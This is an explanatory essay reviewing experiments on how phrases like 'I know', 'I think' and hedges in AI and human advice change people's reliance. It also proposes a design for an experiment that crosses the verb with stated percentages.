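People relied on Marvin 56 percentage points more often after "I know" than after "I think", and chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Everyone relied on Marvin after "I know", but 14 people wanted to look the answer up after "I think". If the two phrases had the same effect, each of those 14 would have been equally likely to do the reverse. The probability that all 14 would differ in the same direction would then be 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, or about 1 in 8,000.

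Five more people relied on Marvin after "I believe" than after "I think". Even if nobody relied on it only after "I think", the same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. If anyone did, the evidence is weaker still. This experiment is therefore not a reliable basis for predicting that replacing "I think" with "I believe" in an interface will change behaviour.

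The experiment also doesn't show a clear difference between "I know" and "I'm sure". The results for the two phrases differed by only three people, which would happen by chance about one time in four. Eight other phrases also reached 100%, including "I am confident" and "with absolute certainty", neither of which is factive. So the results give no sign that people relied on "know" because it presupposes that the claim is true, rather than because it sounds certain. They don't rule this out either, because once everybody relies on a phrase, an additional effect can't raise the rate any further.

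The rates are noisy, even for phrases that are nearly identical. "I am not confident, maybe it's" appears in the list twice, once at 0% and once at 8%, and the version with "I'm" is at 20%. The rate was 100% for "I am confident" and 92% for "I'm confident". Differences of this size between two verbs therefore mean very little.

People relied on some phrases much more often than on others with nearly the same meaning. The rate was 68% for "It is likely" but 24% for "It is probable", and 80% for "I'm pretty certain" but 52% for "I'm pretty sure". However, a hundred phrases form almost 5,000 pairs, so anyone who searches them for surprising gaps will find some that are due to luck. The comparison between "know" and "think" doesn't have this problem, because linguists and psychologists had reasons to expect a difference long before anyone ran the experiment.

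### What the percentages mean

The rate depends on both what people infer from the phrase and how sure they want to be before acting. Each participant either relied on Marvin or didn't, so a rate of 44% for "I think" does not mean that they took the answer to be 44% likely. Suppose that all 25 understood "I think it's" as a probability of 75%. The 11 who relied on it would then have action thresholds below 0.75, and the other 14 would have higher thresholds. Zhou and colleagues noticed that some people relied on phrases in the middle of the range, such as "I'm fairly sure", and others didn't.

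Participants had little basis for deciding how confident an answer had to sound before they relied on it, because they lost nothing by being wrong or by looking up the capital. Anyone who cared about being right should therefore have always checked, yet on average people relied on 86% of the plain statements and 89% of the phrases that expressed certainty. They may have imagined that looking things up would take effort, or they may have judged only how trustworthy the phrase sounded. If more had depended on the answer, as when shipping vaccines, the same people might well have checked even after "I know".

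The researchers hid the answer so that participants would have to decide based on the opening words. A person who reads "I think it's Ngerulmud" may remember seeing that name on a map of Palau, or may find it implausible, which could affect their decision. Hiding the name let the researchers attribute differences in reliance to the opening words with more confidence.

It also probably made the differences larger than they would be in ordinary use. Participants had almost no other information to judge by, and seeing 106 openings in a row made the contrasts between them conspicuous. On average, people relied on phrases that expressed doubt 9.5% of the time, about 80 points less than phrases that expressed certainty. Most of the doubtful phrases expressed doubt twice ("I'm not sure, maybe it's"). In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people saw the whole answer with links to sources, and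 those shown first-person doubt agreed with the AI only six points less than those shown none. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only half of the answers in the first group contained doubt and the experiment measured agreement. Still, the effect of a hedge in a real product is probably closer to six points than to eighty.

The 56-point gap between "know" and "think" resembles *D*, but *D* is the difference in how people act after the two verbs when the AI states the same confidence with both. Marvin stated no confidence, so, as with ShapeBot, the whole gap could arise because people thought the answer was more likely to be right after "I know". The experiment shows that the verb matters when it is the main clue to how likely the answer is to be right. It didn't test whether the verb would still matter if the AI also said it was "80% confident".

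The wording was a much weaker clue to whether an answer was right than participants' behaviour implied. Zhou and colleagues also gave nine language models a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where random guessing would score 25%. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time. Accuracy therefore differed by 21 points between the two kinds of phrase, while people's reliance differed by 80 points. Newer models are more accurate, but their wording is still an unreliable guide. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models still struggle to use different markers for different levels of internal confidence, although they rank the markers in a somewhat consistent order across tasks. Larger models used each phrase at a steadier level of confidence,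 but they were no better at using different phrases for different levels.

### ShapeBot: the verb beside a visible answer

Zhang, Lee and Carter's experiments with ShapeBot are closer to how people normally use an assistant. Participants guessed the shape themselves before they saw ShapeBot's answer. After their final decision, they learned whether they were right, and they could earn bonus points. They could therefore weigh the wording of the answer against their own judgment and ShapeBot's past accuracy.

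In the first study, the researchers kept the wording the same and varied how well ShapeBot's abilities complemented the participant's, from an assistant that was good at the same shapes to one that was good at exactly the shapes the participant was not. People noticed the difference, relied more on the assistant that made up for their weaknesses, and performed better as a result. *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise* reports that their trust didn't always follow the same pattern.

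The second study added the explanations, worded either in embracing language, which raised people's agreement with the assistant, or in distancing language, which lowered it. The wording varied between "knows" and "thinks" and between the first and the third person. The abstract of the published paper, *You Complete Me*, describes such wording as a way of communicating expertise. An assistant that is weak on certain shapes could use distancing language for those to steer people towards their own judgment.

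The effect was in the same direction as in Marvin's game, in a task where people had other information. The result can't show how much of the effect comes from the verb, because changing "ShapeBot thinks" to "I know" also changes the subject, and people may respond differently to an assistant that speaks as "I", whatever verb follows. The published summaries also give only the direction of the effect, not its size, so it's unclear whether the verb still matters much once people see the answer, or whether the effect shrinks to a few points, as it did with Kim and colleagues' hedges.

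ShapeBot predates ChatGPT, and Marvin's phrases came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which their developers have long since replaced. People who have since used chatbots for years may read "I think" differently from people who were seeing it in an AI answer for the first time.

### The same people in two languages

The closest thing to a replication is *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), which repeated the hidden-answer game with bilingual speakers. The researchers recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person answered 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, with the order of the languages chosen at random. Because the same people answered in both languages, a difference between the two can't be due to one group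 being more trusting than another.

The openings came from newer models than Marvin's, mainly GPT-4o. Speakers of each language first rated how certain the phrases sounded, and the researchers sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong. Their English examples are "I think" for a weak phrase and "I am 100% sure it is" for a strong one. Each half of the game contained five weak phrases, fifteen moderate ones, five strong ones and five plain statements.

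In English, people relied on strong phrases 66% of the time, far below the 89% in the earlier experiment, although the game was nearly the same. The later participants were bilingual, the phrases were different, and the researchers defined "strong" by ratings rather than by their own reading, so several explanations are possible. The drop is a good reason not to treat the percentages in the phrase table as constants. The order of the phrases was more consistent between the experiments. People again relied less on an answer that expressed doubt, and they again treated plain statements as confident. They relied on plain statements even more than on strong phrases.

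People relied on answers with strong phrases 55% of the time in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied on answers more in Japanese than in English with every kind of phrase, including weak ones. The same person was less likely to want to check an answer in Japanese than one with a comparable phrase in English.

Rathi and colleagues connect this with how often Japanese speakers hedge. If speakers use the equivalent of "I think" in most sentences, partly out of habit or politeness, listeners can infer little from it about the speakers' evidence. Listeners hear no doubt in "I think you're standing on my foot" for the same reason. The models also hedged often in Japanese. Weak phrases made up 59% of GPT-4o's markers in Japanese and about 4% in English. In Mandarin, the models produced so few weak phrases that the researchers had to leave the language out of the experiment with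 people.

One might expect all that hedging to protect Japanese users. To find out, Rathi and colleagues estimated how likely a person is to rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain. They multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of strong phrases that people relied on:

- In English, 11.3% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong and people relied on 66.3% of strong phrases, so the risk is 0.113 × 0.663, or about 7.5%.
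- In Japanese, the figures were 14.9% and 78.9%, so the risk is about 11.7%.

For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. Multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That holds when they can't see the answer, but a user who sees a wrong answer will sometimes recognise it. The error rates also come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from geography trivia. The comparison between languages is more trustworthy than the percentages.

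The comparison is also imperfect because the Japanese phrases were ones the models had produced in Japanese, so they didn't match the English phrases one for one. Raters within each language agreed only moderately on which phrases were weak or strong, and slightly less in Japanese than in English. Some of the difference between languages could therefore come from which phrases were in each group. Even so, the experiment shows that it is unsafe to translate "I think" word for word in a product and assume that users in another country will check answers as often.

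### Plain statements at the top of the scale

More certain wording seems to bring more reliance across the phrases from "I'm guessing" to "I know". Plain statements contain no claim to certainty, yet people in both hidden-answer experiments treated them much like the most confident phrases.

A larger experiment with visible answers found something similar. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an AI answer changed people's existing beliefs. Its 304 American participants judged factual claims, such as one about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and opinions from an online debating forum. They set a slider from 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100%, read an AI response, and then set it again. The slider couldn't rest on 50%, so everyone had to take a side.

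The experimenters had a language model write each response in three tones. The low-confidence version contained hedges such as "I'm not sure" or "It is not clear", and the high-confidence version contained phrases such as "I am confident" or "Undoubtedly". The version they call medium confidence was a plain statement with no such phrases, not even a moderate one like "I think". They also varied the amount of detail. Some responses gave one source and one key fact, and others gave at least two of each plus statistics.

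They distinguished two kinds of change. Someone who moves from 40% to 70% after the AI supports a claim has shifted 30 points towards the AI and has also switched sides. Someone who moves from 60% to 90% has shifted just as far without switching. Each tone appeared equally often, with these results:

| Tone of the response | Average shift towards the AI, in points | Influence of the AI as participants rated it (0–100) | Times people moved away from the AI's position |
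|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 56.7 | 553 |
| Plain | 15.6 | 63.1 | 429 |
| Assertive | 13.2 | 61.9 | 425 |

Wu and colleagues had predicted that more confident wording would change beliefs more. Hedges did reduce the AI's influence, but plain statements, not assertive ones, changed beliefs the most. Plain wording also roughly doubled the odds of someone switching sides compared with hedged wording, while assertive wording had no significant effect on switching. Wu and colleagues suggest that an overconfident tone may provoke resistance. Readers might also wonder why a simple fact needs a word like "undoubtedly".

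The evidence that people rely more on plain wording than on assertive wording is weaker than the evidence that they rely less on hedged wording. The statistical analysis compared plain and assertive wording with hedged wording, but not with each other. Because the design is balanced, a direct comparison should have about the same standard error as those comparisons, 1.16 points. The gap between plain and assertive wording is 2.4 points, so it would only narrowly pass the usual significance test. It is safer to conclude that assertive phrases did not increase reliance beyond that of a plain statement, which agrees with both hidden-answer experiments.

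Deleting "I know" and "I'm certain" from a system's answers would probably do little to reduce overreliance, because people seem to rely on the remaining plain statements about as much. To make people check more, the system would have to express doubt where there is reason to. Zhou and colleagues recommend that language models do this without being asked, and use plain statements only when they are confident.

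Hedging also has a drawback. In the factual task of Wu and colleagues' experiment, the AI was always right, so every hedge weakened a correct answer. Participants didn't know the AI was always right, but their judgments improved from 63% correct to 80% after they read its responses. Across both tasks, participants moved away from the AI's position after more than a fifth of the hedged responses. In some of these cases they had misread which side the AI was on, but hedges didn't make such misreadings noticeably more common.

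The wording also had much more effect on participants whose first slider setting was near the middle than on those who already held a firm view. This helps explain the very large gaps in Marvin's game, where the researchers deliberately chose capitals that hardly anyone knows. An assistant's "I think" probably matters most to people asking about something unfamiliar, who are also the least able to notice a mistake.

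### When the answer comes with reasons

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the detail in an answer influenced whether people switched sides about as much as its tone did. A more detailed answer more than doubled the odds of switching. An answer that begins "I think" and cites two sources may therefore persuade more than "I'm sure" alone, and a list of opening phrases can't show that difference.

Explanations can also mislead people. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Katelyn Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with the help of an AI that explained its suggestions. They varied how assertively the explanations were worded and whether they fit the bird in the picture. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. The same paper describes a follow-up with architectural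 styles, in which people who had received wrong explanations also did worse afterwards, when they worked without the AI.

An experienced birdwatcher can see when an explanation doesn't match the picture, however firmly the AI words it, but a beginner often has to judge the explanation partly by how it sounds. The participants in Marvin's game were all in the beginner's position, so their reliance rates are a better guide to how novices will treat "I know" and "I think" than to how specialists will in their own field.

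## When the number is the same and only the words differ

A reader who fully trusts an AI system's stated 80% should treat the answer the same way whether it begins with "I know" or "I think". Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) state in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* that a rational decision-maker should treat equal probabilities equally, wherever the uncertainty comes from.

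They add that people don't follow the rule. A reader who doubts the 80% has a good reason to ignore the rule, because the verb may indicate how reliable that number is.

### When the verb is evidence about the number

The figures in this example are invented. Half of a reader's sources are reliable and half are unreliable, and the reader can't tell which are which. Claims marked as 80% certain are true 80% of the time when they come from a reliable source, but only 55% of the time when they come from an unreliable one. Reliable sources begin 60% of these claims with "I know", and unreliable sources begin 30% with it. The rest begin with "I think".

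Out of 2,000 claims marked 80%, 1,000 come from each kind of source:

| Verb | Claims from reliable sources | Claims from unreliable sources | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 600 | 300 | 480 + 165 = 645 | 645/900 = 72% |
| "I think" | 400 | 700 | 320 + 385 = 705 | 705/1,100 = 64% |

Reliable sources say "I know" twice as often as unreliable ones, so a source that says it is twice as likely to be reliable as unreliable. The estimate is then 2/3 × 0.80 + 1/3 × 0.55, or about 0.72. A reader who acts only when the estimate is at least 0.70 should therefore act after "I know" but not after "I think", although the stated confidence is 80% both times.

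If the unreliable sources were also right 80% of the time, the estimate would be 0.80 after both verbs and the gap would disappear. But the gap can remain when the numbers are calibrated only on average. Suppose reliable sources are right 95% of the time when they say 80%, and unreliable ones 65%. Claims marked 80% are then true 80% of the time overall, but 85% after "I know" and 76% after "I think". A developer who wants to tell users they can ignore the verb would have to check calibration for each verb separately.

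The two kinds of source could also be two kinds of question that one AI system answers. The system might be reliable on capital cities and unreliable on case law. If it says "I know" more often about capitals, the verb could help a reader who doesn't know about this difference.

Lorson, Cummins and Rohde (2021), in *Strategic Use of (Un)certainty Expressions*, found that people choose between verbs such as "know" and "believe" based on how likely they think an event is and what they want to achieve. In one of their examples, a valuer is certain that a painting isn't worth much, but politely tells the owner "I believe". Someone who only suspects that a friend went to a party without them might say "I know you did" to get a confession. The more often people choose verbs to achieve such goals, the less listeners can infer from the verb about the speaker's evidence.

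Readers of AI answers have reason to doubt the verb as well as the number. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), which tested short answers in English, concluded that the markers models generate are unreliable. If a system uses "I know" as often on questions it handles badly as on those it handles well, the estimate in the example stays at 67.5% after either verb. A reader who has learned from human speakers that "I know" indicates better evidence would then have no good reason to adjust the 80%.

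### "I am 80% certain" and "There is an 80% probability"

Psychologists have compared sentences that give the same percentage in different words. Most of these studies compare internal phrasing, which places the uncertainty in the speaker ("I am 80% certain"), with external phrasing, which places it in the world ("There is an 80% probability"). The studies did not compare "know" and "think".

*Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) studied a related contrast, between "I am X% sure" and "I think there is an X% chance". "I'm 75% sure" sounds natural about whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, a fact that someone could know. "I think there's a 75% chance" sounds more natural about a coin landing heads at least once in two flips. The study found this pattern in two years of *New York Times* articles and in participants' choices. It also applied both phrases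 to the same events, and listeners took "sure" to mean that the speaker had thought about the particular case and had a feeling of knowing, and "chance" to mean that the speaker had thought about how often such things happen.

People can infer different reasoning from the same percentage. In *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) had 192 people rate how objective eight sentences sounded, all of which gave an 80% probability of rain the next day. A rating of 1 meant the sentence reflected the speaker's own opinion, and 4 meant it reflected objective facts, computation or consensus.

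| Personal opening | Average | Impersonal opening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 | It is 80% certain | 3.04 |
| I am 80% sure | 2.08 | It is 80% sure | 2.89 |
| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 | There is an 80% probability | 3.12 |
| I'd say there is an 80% chance | 1.81 | There is an 80% chance | 3.01 |

The most useful comparison here is between the sentences with "probability", which differ only in the words "I think". Adding those words lowered the rating by 1.11 points on a scale that spans three points, so "think" can change how people regard a claim even when the number stays the same. The experiment had no matching sentence with "I know", and participants rated the sentences without having to act on them.

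Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen studied something closer to action in a 2016 paper whose title begins "There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain". According to Juanchich and colleagues, Løhre and Teigen asked people how high a probability would have to be before one should advise a patient to take a new treatment. People wanted at least 60% with external phrasing ("There is a probability") and about 69% with internal phrasing ("I am certain"). A person whose thresholds matched these averages would recommend the treatment after "There is a 65% probability" but not after "I am 65% certain".

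The nine-point gap could arise without people wanting stronger evidence when the speaker said "I". They may have wanted the same real probability in both cases, but expected a person who claims to be 69% certain to be overestimating. If so, they were adjusting as in the invented example, using the wording to judge how far to trust the number.

Craig Fox and Bertram Malle found what looks like the opposite in an unpublished 1997 manuscript, which Juanchich and colleagues describe. Participants chose between two houses in an earthquake zone. An expert was "95% sure" (internal phrasing) that one would withstand an earthquake, and believed there was "a 95% chance" (external phrasing) that the other would. Between 60% and 70% of participants chose the "95% sure" house. In another study, most people preferred the internal phrasing when the adviser was a professor, but the external phrasing when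 the adviser was an undergraduate.

These choices are unusually relevant because both options were stated with the same confidence. But the choices were hypothetical, and the two sentences appeared side by side with nothing else to separate the options, so even a very weak preference could have decided the answer. The results don't show whether anyone would still choose the "sure" house if the other had a 96% chance of surviving.

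### Whether expertise reverses the effect

Juanchich and colleagues tested the role of expertise with football predictions. In their third experiment, 256 French speakers read predictions by Leo, a member of the public taking part in a survey. For example, Leo said either "I am almost certain" or "It is almost certain" that Borussia Dortmund would win. People found the "It is" predictions more informative and more likely to be based on statistics. Their willingness to use a prediction in a bet depended on both the wording and the probability it expressed. The paper is inconsistent about which wording made people more willing at higher probabilities. Its results section implies that it was "It is", but its discussion says it was "I am".

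The fourth experiment, with 81 psychology students, described the speaker as either an expert who had watched every match for five years or a novice who had seen a few matches long ago. The expert seemed more knowledgeable when using "I am" than "It is", while the reverse was true for the novice. Willingness to bet followed the same pattern, but that result fell short of the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.07). Each combination of speaker and phrasing had only about 20 students, and nobody placed a real bet.

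Juanchich (2024) summarises the research as showing that people trust external phrasing more, except when an expert is talking. The evidence for that exception comes largely from these 81 students and an unpublished manuscript, so it would be premature to word an AI system's answers differently because users consider it an expert.

The researchers also asked what probability the speaker was conveying, and found no difference between "I am" and "It is". The wording could still have affected people's willingness to act by changing their own estimates, because someone can understand that Leo means "about 80%" and still think he is wrong. The paper also reports identical averages for this check in both experiments, to two decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

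### What else changed in these sentences

Fox and Ülkümen object that Løhre and Teigen often changed two things at once. "I am 80% certain" and "There is an 80% probability" differ both in their subject and in whether they mention certainty or probability, so either difference could explain people's responses. Two of Løhre and Teigen's five studies changed only the subject, but none varied both parts independently. Fox and Ülkümen therefore used all the combinations in their rain experiment.

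Teigen and Løhre replied that this experiment had a similar problem. "I think there is an 80% probability" contains two subjects and two expressions of uncertainty, whereas "I am 80% certain" contains one of each. The same objection applies to "I think it's Nouakchott, 80% confident". One reader may take "I think" and "80%" as describing the same doubt and put the probability at 0.8. Another may take "I think" as further doubt about the 80% and give a lower probability.

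Juanchich and colleagues point out that some of Løhre and Teigen's participants filled in the percentages themselves. In a football example, the average was 57% for "I am … certain" and 45% for "It is … certain". If people then saw the speaker who said "I" as more of a supporter of the team, the higher number could be the reason. Juanchich and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out numbers and changing only the pronoun, so their experiments can't show how much the pronoun matters to someone who also sees a percentage.

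### Advice with a percentage always in view

In the doctoral thesis *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) measured how much people changed their answers after reading advice that always included a percentage. In the first of five experiments, 30 people judged whether historical events happened before or after a given year. Another 30 judged whether a city's temperature on a future date would be above or below a given figure. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, read some advice, and could then move the slider.

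Each participant had two advisers. One wrote "I am 80% confident that…", or used "sure" or "certain". The other wrote "There is a 80% chance that…", or used "probability" or "likelihood". A computer generated both advisers' advice in the same way, so neither had an advantage in accuracy or stated confidence. Woo expected people to prefer "confident" for historical dates, which someone could know, and "chance" for future temperatures.

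Woo calculated an adviser's influence by taking the average change in a participant's confidence when the adviser agreed, and subtracting the average change when the adviser disagreed. If agreement raised confidence by 10 points and disagreement lowered it by 18, the influence would be 10 − (−18) = 28. Three of the experiments used the same two tasks:

| Experiment and task | Influence with "confident", "sure" or "certain" | Influence with "chance", "probability" or "likelihood" |
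|---|---|---|
| 1, historical dates | 28.2 | 27.7 |
| 1, temperatures | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| 2, historical dates | 27.6 | 20.0 |
| 2, temperatures | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| 5, historical dates | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| 5, temperatures | 19.0 | 20.2 |

Only the second experiment produced the expected pattern, and it did not recur when Woo repeated that experiment as the fifth. In the first and fifth experiments, the data were four to five times as probable if the two advisers had equal influence overall as if they didn't. The third and fourth experiments used other tasks and gave the prediction little support.

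Many participants hadn't noticed the wording. At the end, Woo asked them to match six phrases to the two advisers. Guessing would give three correct matches on average, and participants averaged 3.2 in the first experiment. For the second, Woo gave the advisers photographs and names and put the key words in capitals, but the average rose only to 3.7. Woo suggests that people may have concentrated on the advisers' answers instead of their phrasing.

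Something similar could happen with "I know" and "I think". In Marvin's game, the opening words were people's only clue. If a percentage appeared beside the verb, people would have a more precise clue and might pay little attention to the verb. But Woo's experiments don't prove that they would ignore it. "Know" and "think" differ more in strength than "confident" and "chance" do, and an experiment with 60 people could easily fail to detect a difference of a few points.

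### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) distinguishes advisers who seem unsure of what they are saying from advisers who say confidently that the outcome is uncertain. It reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In many of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice was good because it came from betting markets, but the researchers varied its wording. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples such as "The Chicago Cubs will win this game" and "There is a 57 percent chance" that they will. Some advisers began with "I am not sure".

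People rated advice lower when the adviser was unsure, but they didn't mind uncertain advice itself. According to *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's account of the studies, participants rated "There is a 57% chance" above a flat prediction, "I am X% confident" about the same as one, and "will probably win" lower. They were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. More than four in five chose an adviser who said "about a 57% chance" over one who made flat predictions.

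The researchers varied the adviser's confidence and the certainty of the advice independently, so some people read a percentage after "I am not sure" and others read one without that opening. The opening lowered the ratings, whether or not the advice included a percentage. This is good evidence that the words around a number still affect how people judge the advice. It is weaker evidence about "I think", because "I am not sure" explicitly expresses doubt. Someone who reads "I think it's Nouakchott, 80% confident" may think the adviser is unsure, or that the adviser knows exactly how uncertain the answer is.

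Wording can also affect how competent a person seems. In an experiment from Løhre and Teigen's *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, 259 people read about leaders choosing between two options, such as innovation projects. Leaders seemed much less competent if they said "I am quite uncertain which option has the greater promise" than if they said "It is quite uncertain" (the difference was nearly one standard deviation). When the leaders were certain, the pronoun made no difference. In a second experiment, participants rated uncertain leaders as more competent if they gathered more information before choosing than if they chose straight away. Admitting doubt may therefore do less harm to an adviser's perceived competence when it leads them to check.

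None of these experiments compares "know" with "think". "I know" and "I think" are both internal phrasing because the speaker is the subject, so research comparing "I" with "it" can't predict which of them people will act on more. Unlike "know", the words "sure", "certain" and "confident" aren't factive, meaning they don't presuppose that the claim is true. When the researchers used "I think", it was mostly to make a sentence about probability sound personal. The experiments show that people can respond to more than the number, but not whether *D*, the difference in acting after "knows" and "thinks" at the same stated confidence, is large, small or zero.

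### An experiment that would settle the question for AI

No published study of AI answers appears to have combined "knows" and "thinks" with stated percentages. An experiment that did so could borrow much of its design from research on human advisers.

Participants would answer difficult factual questions with an AI system's help. Each answer would contain "I know", "I think" or neither, and would give a confidence of 60%, 80% or 95%, or no percentage. The version with neither phrase ("It's Nouakchott, 80% confident") is needed to tell whether "know" increases reliance or "think" reduces it. The versions without a percentage would show whether the large gap from Marvin's game appears with these questions, and how much of it remains once people see a number.

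The experimenters would choose the verb at random for each answer, and separately choose whether the answer is correct. Otherwise "know" might appear more often with correct answers, which some participants would recognise. Of the answers marked 80%, exactly 80% should be correct whether they use "know", "think" or neither. The numbers would then be accurate, and the verb would add no information about whether an answer was correct. The experimenters could also use the wrong answers to measure *D* separately for overreliance.

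Gaertig and Simmons paid people more for correct predictions, but an experiment about reliance should also make people lose money when they use a wrong answer and let them check answers first. Suppose that participants gain £2 by using a correct answer and lose £3 by using a wrong one, but can pay £0.75 to have the answer checked and then use it only if it is right. If the probability that the answer is correct is *p*, using it at once yields 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) pounds on average, and checking yields 2*p* − 0.75. The two are equal when *p* is 0.75. Someone who takes "80%" at face value should therefore use the answer at once, while someone who lowers it to 70% after reading "I think" should pay for the check. Rounds with other stakes would show whether the verb matters at other thresholds.

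Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between an adviser's forecast and their own. In all but one of the paper's studies, people tended to choose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference wasn't always significant. This measure would also be useful here because it shows whether people prefer the advice to their own judgment, which matters when they already have an opinion.

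The experiment would also have to be much larger than Woo's. If each person makes one decision and about half use the answer without checking, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires around 390 people per verb. A 5-point difference requires around 1,570. Having each person make several decisions would reduce these numbers, but seeing both verbs many times could make people notice a contrast they would otherwise miss. The researchers could check for this by analysing everyone's first decision separately. At the end, they should ask who remembers the wording, as Woo did.

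To find out why the verb matters, half of the participants would learn beforehand that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time after either verb, and would see a record that proves it. The rest would learn nothing about accuracy. Everyone would also estimate how likely some of the answers are to be right, preferably on separate questions so that making an estimate doesn't influence the decision. The possible results would have different explanations:

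| *D* without information about accuracy | *D* with proof that the numbers are accurate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About zero | About zero | People go by the number and ignore the verb |
| Positive | About zero | People use the verb to judge how far to trust the number |
| Positive | Positive, but estimates are higher after "know" | People still adjust the number after they have reason to trust it |
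| Positive | Positive, with equal estimates | The verb changes how sure people want to be before they act |

Only the last result would show that "know" works as a kind of permission.

### The trouble with "I know, 60% confident"

A study that pairs every verb with every percentage will include answers like "I know it's Nouakchott, 60% confident". People might act on that answer less just because it nearly contradicts itself. But if the study leaves such pairs out, "know" will appear only with high percentages, and participants could learn to treat the word as a sign of a high percentage.

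The experimenters could limit all three verb conditions to high percentages, such as 90%, 95% and 99%, because "I know, 99% confident" is less jarring than "I know, 60% confident". But most people would probably act on a 99% answer at ordinary stakes, so a mistake would have to cost far more than a correct answer earns for the verb to make a difference. The results also wouldn't show what happens at 60%, where a reader most needs to be careful.

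The number could also come from the screen instead of the AI system. The system could write "I know it's Nouakchott", and the screen could add "Answers like this are right 60% of the time". These statements are compatible, because a confident speaker can have a poor record, and the format resembles a product that displays a confidence score beside the answer. However, the reader has to decide which of two sources to believe when they seem to disagree. Any effect of the verb might be smaller or larger than when the verb and the number appear in the same sentence.

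The number could also be part of what the system claims to know, as in "I know there's a 60% chance that it's Nouakchott". This sounds as natural as the same sentence with "I think", but "know" applies to the percentage rather than the city. People might act more often after "know" because they consider the percentage more accurate, even though both sentences put the chance of Nouakchott at 60%. This would be worth testing for forecasts, where an exact probability may be the best available answer, but it wouldn't measure the effect of claiming to know the capital.

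Whichever version they use, the researchers could add "I'm sure it's Nouakchott" with the same percentages. "I'm sure" conflicts with "60% confident" about as much as "I know" does, but it doesn't presuppose that the answer is true. If people act on it as often as on "I know", that presupposition probably adds little. If "know" increases reliance both when the percentage is in the same sentence and when it is on a separate part of the screen, the oddity of the combined sentence is unlikely to be the reason.

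## Who is said to know: "I", "the system" and beliefs about AI minds

Unlike "The system knows it's Nouakchott", "I know it's Nouakchott" sounds like a person speaking. The subject could affect people's readiness to act even when the verb is the same. "I" might make the system seem more human, or make it clear that "not sure" describes the system's own uncertainty. Most of the evidence about subjects comes from phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "Here's what I found", rather than from "know" and "think".

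### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In their medical experiment, Kim and colleagues compared two ways of expressing doubt. The AI search engine used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" with 92 participants, and impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" with 94. Another 104 people saw the answers without hedges, and 114 worked without the AI.

The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the experimenters changed only the opening words. Unhedged answers opened with "Yes" or "No". In the two hedged groups, a hedge replaced that word in half of the answers, chosen at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

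| | No hedges | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Final answers that were correct | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no hedges. Only the first-person hedges had significant effects, but the impersonal ones changed agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same direction by about half as much. With fewer than a hundred people in each hedged group, an effect of that size is hard to tell from chance. The results therefore don't show that "It's not clear" has no effect. They also don't show that it affects agreement less than "I'm not sure", because the two hedged groups differed significantly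 from each other only in willingness to use the system.

If the first-person form really is stronger, participants' own explanations suggest why. Kim and colleagues asked them when and why the AI expressed uncertainty. In the first-person group, 20.7% (19 people) mentioned limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% (7 people) in the impersonal group. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources (51.5% against 41.3%), although chance could easily explain that difference. Someone who blames the AI rather than a hard question has a reason to distrust its other answers as well.

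Agreement with individual answers fits this explanation. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant drop of about 14 points. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop. So the first-person group agreed less overall because it agreed with fewer of the unhedged answers. Reading "I'm not sure" a few times may have made people warier of everything the system told them. Kim and colleagues analysed the two groups separately here and did not test the difference between them, so testing this idea would take a separate experiment.

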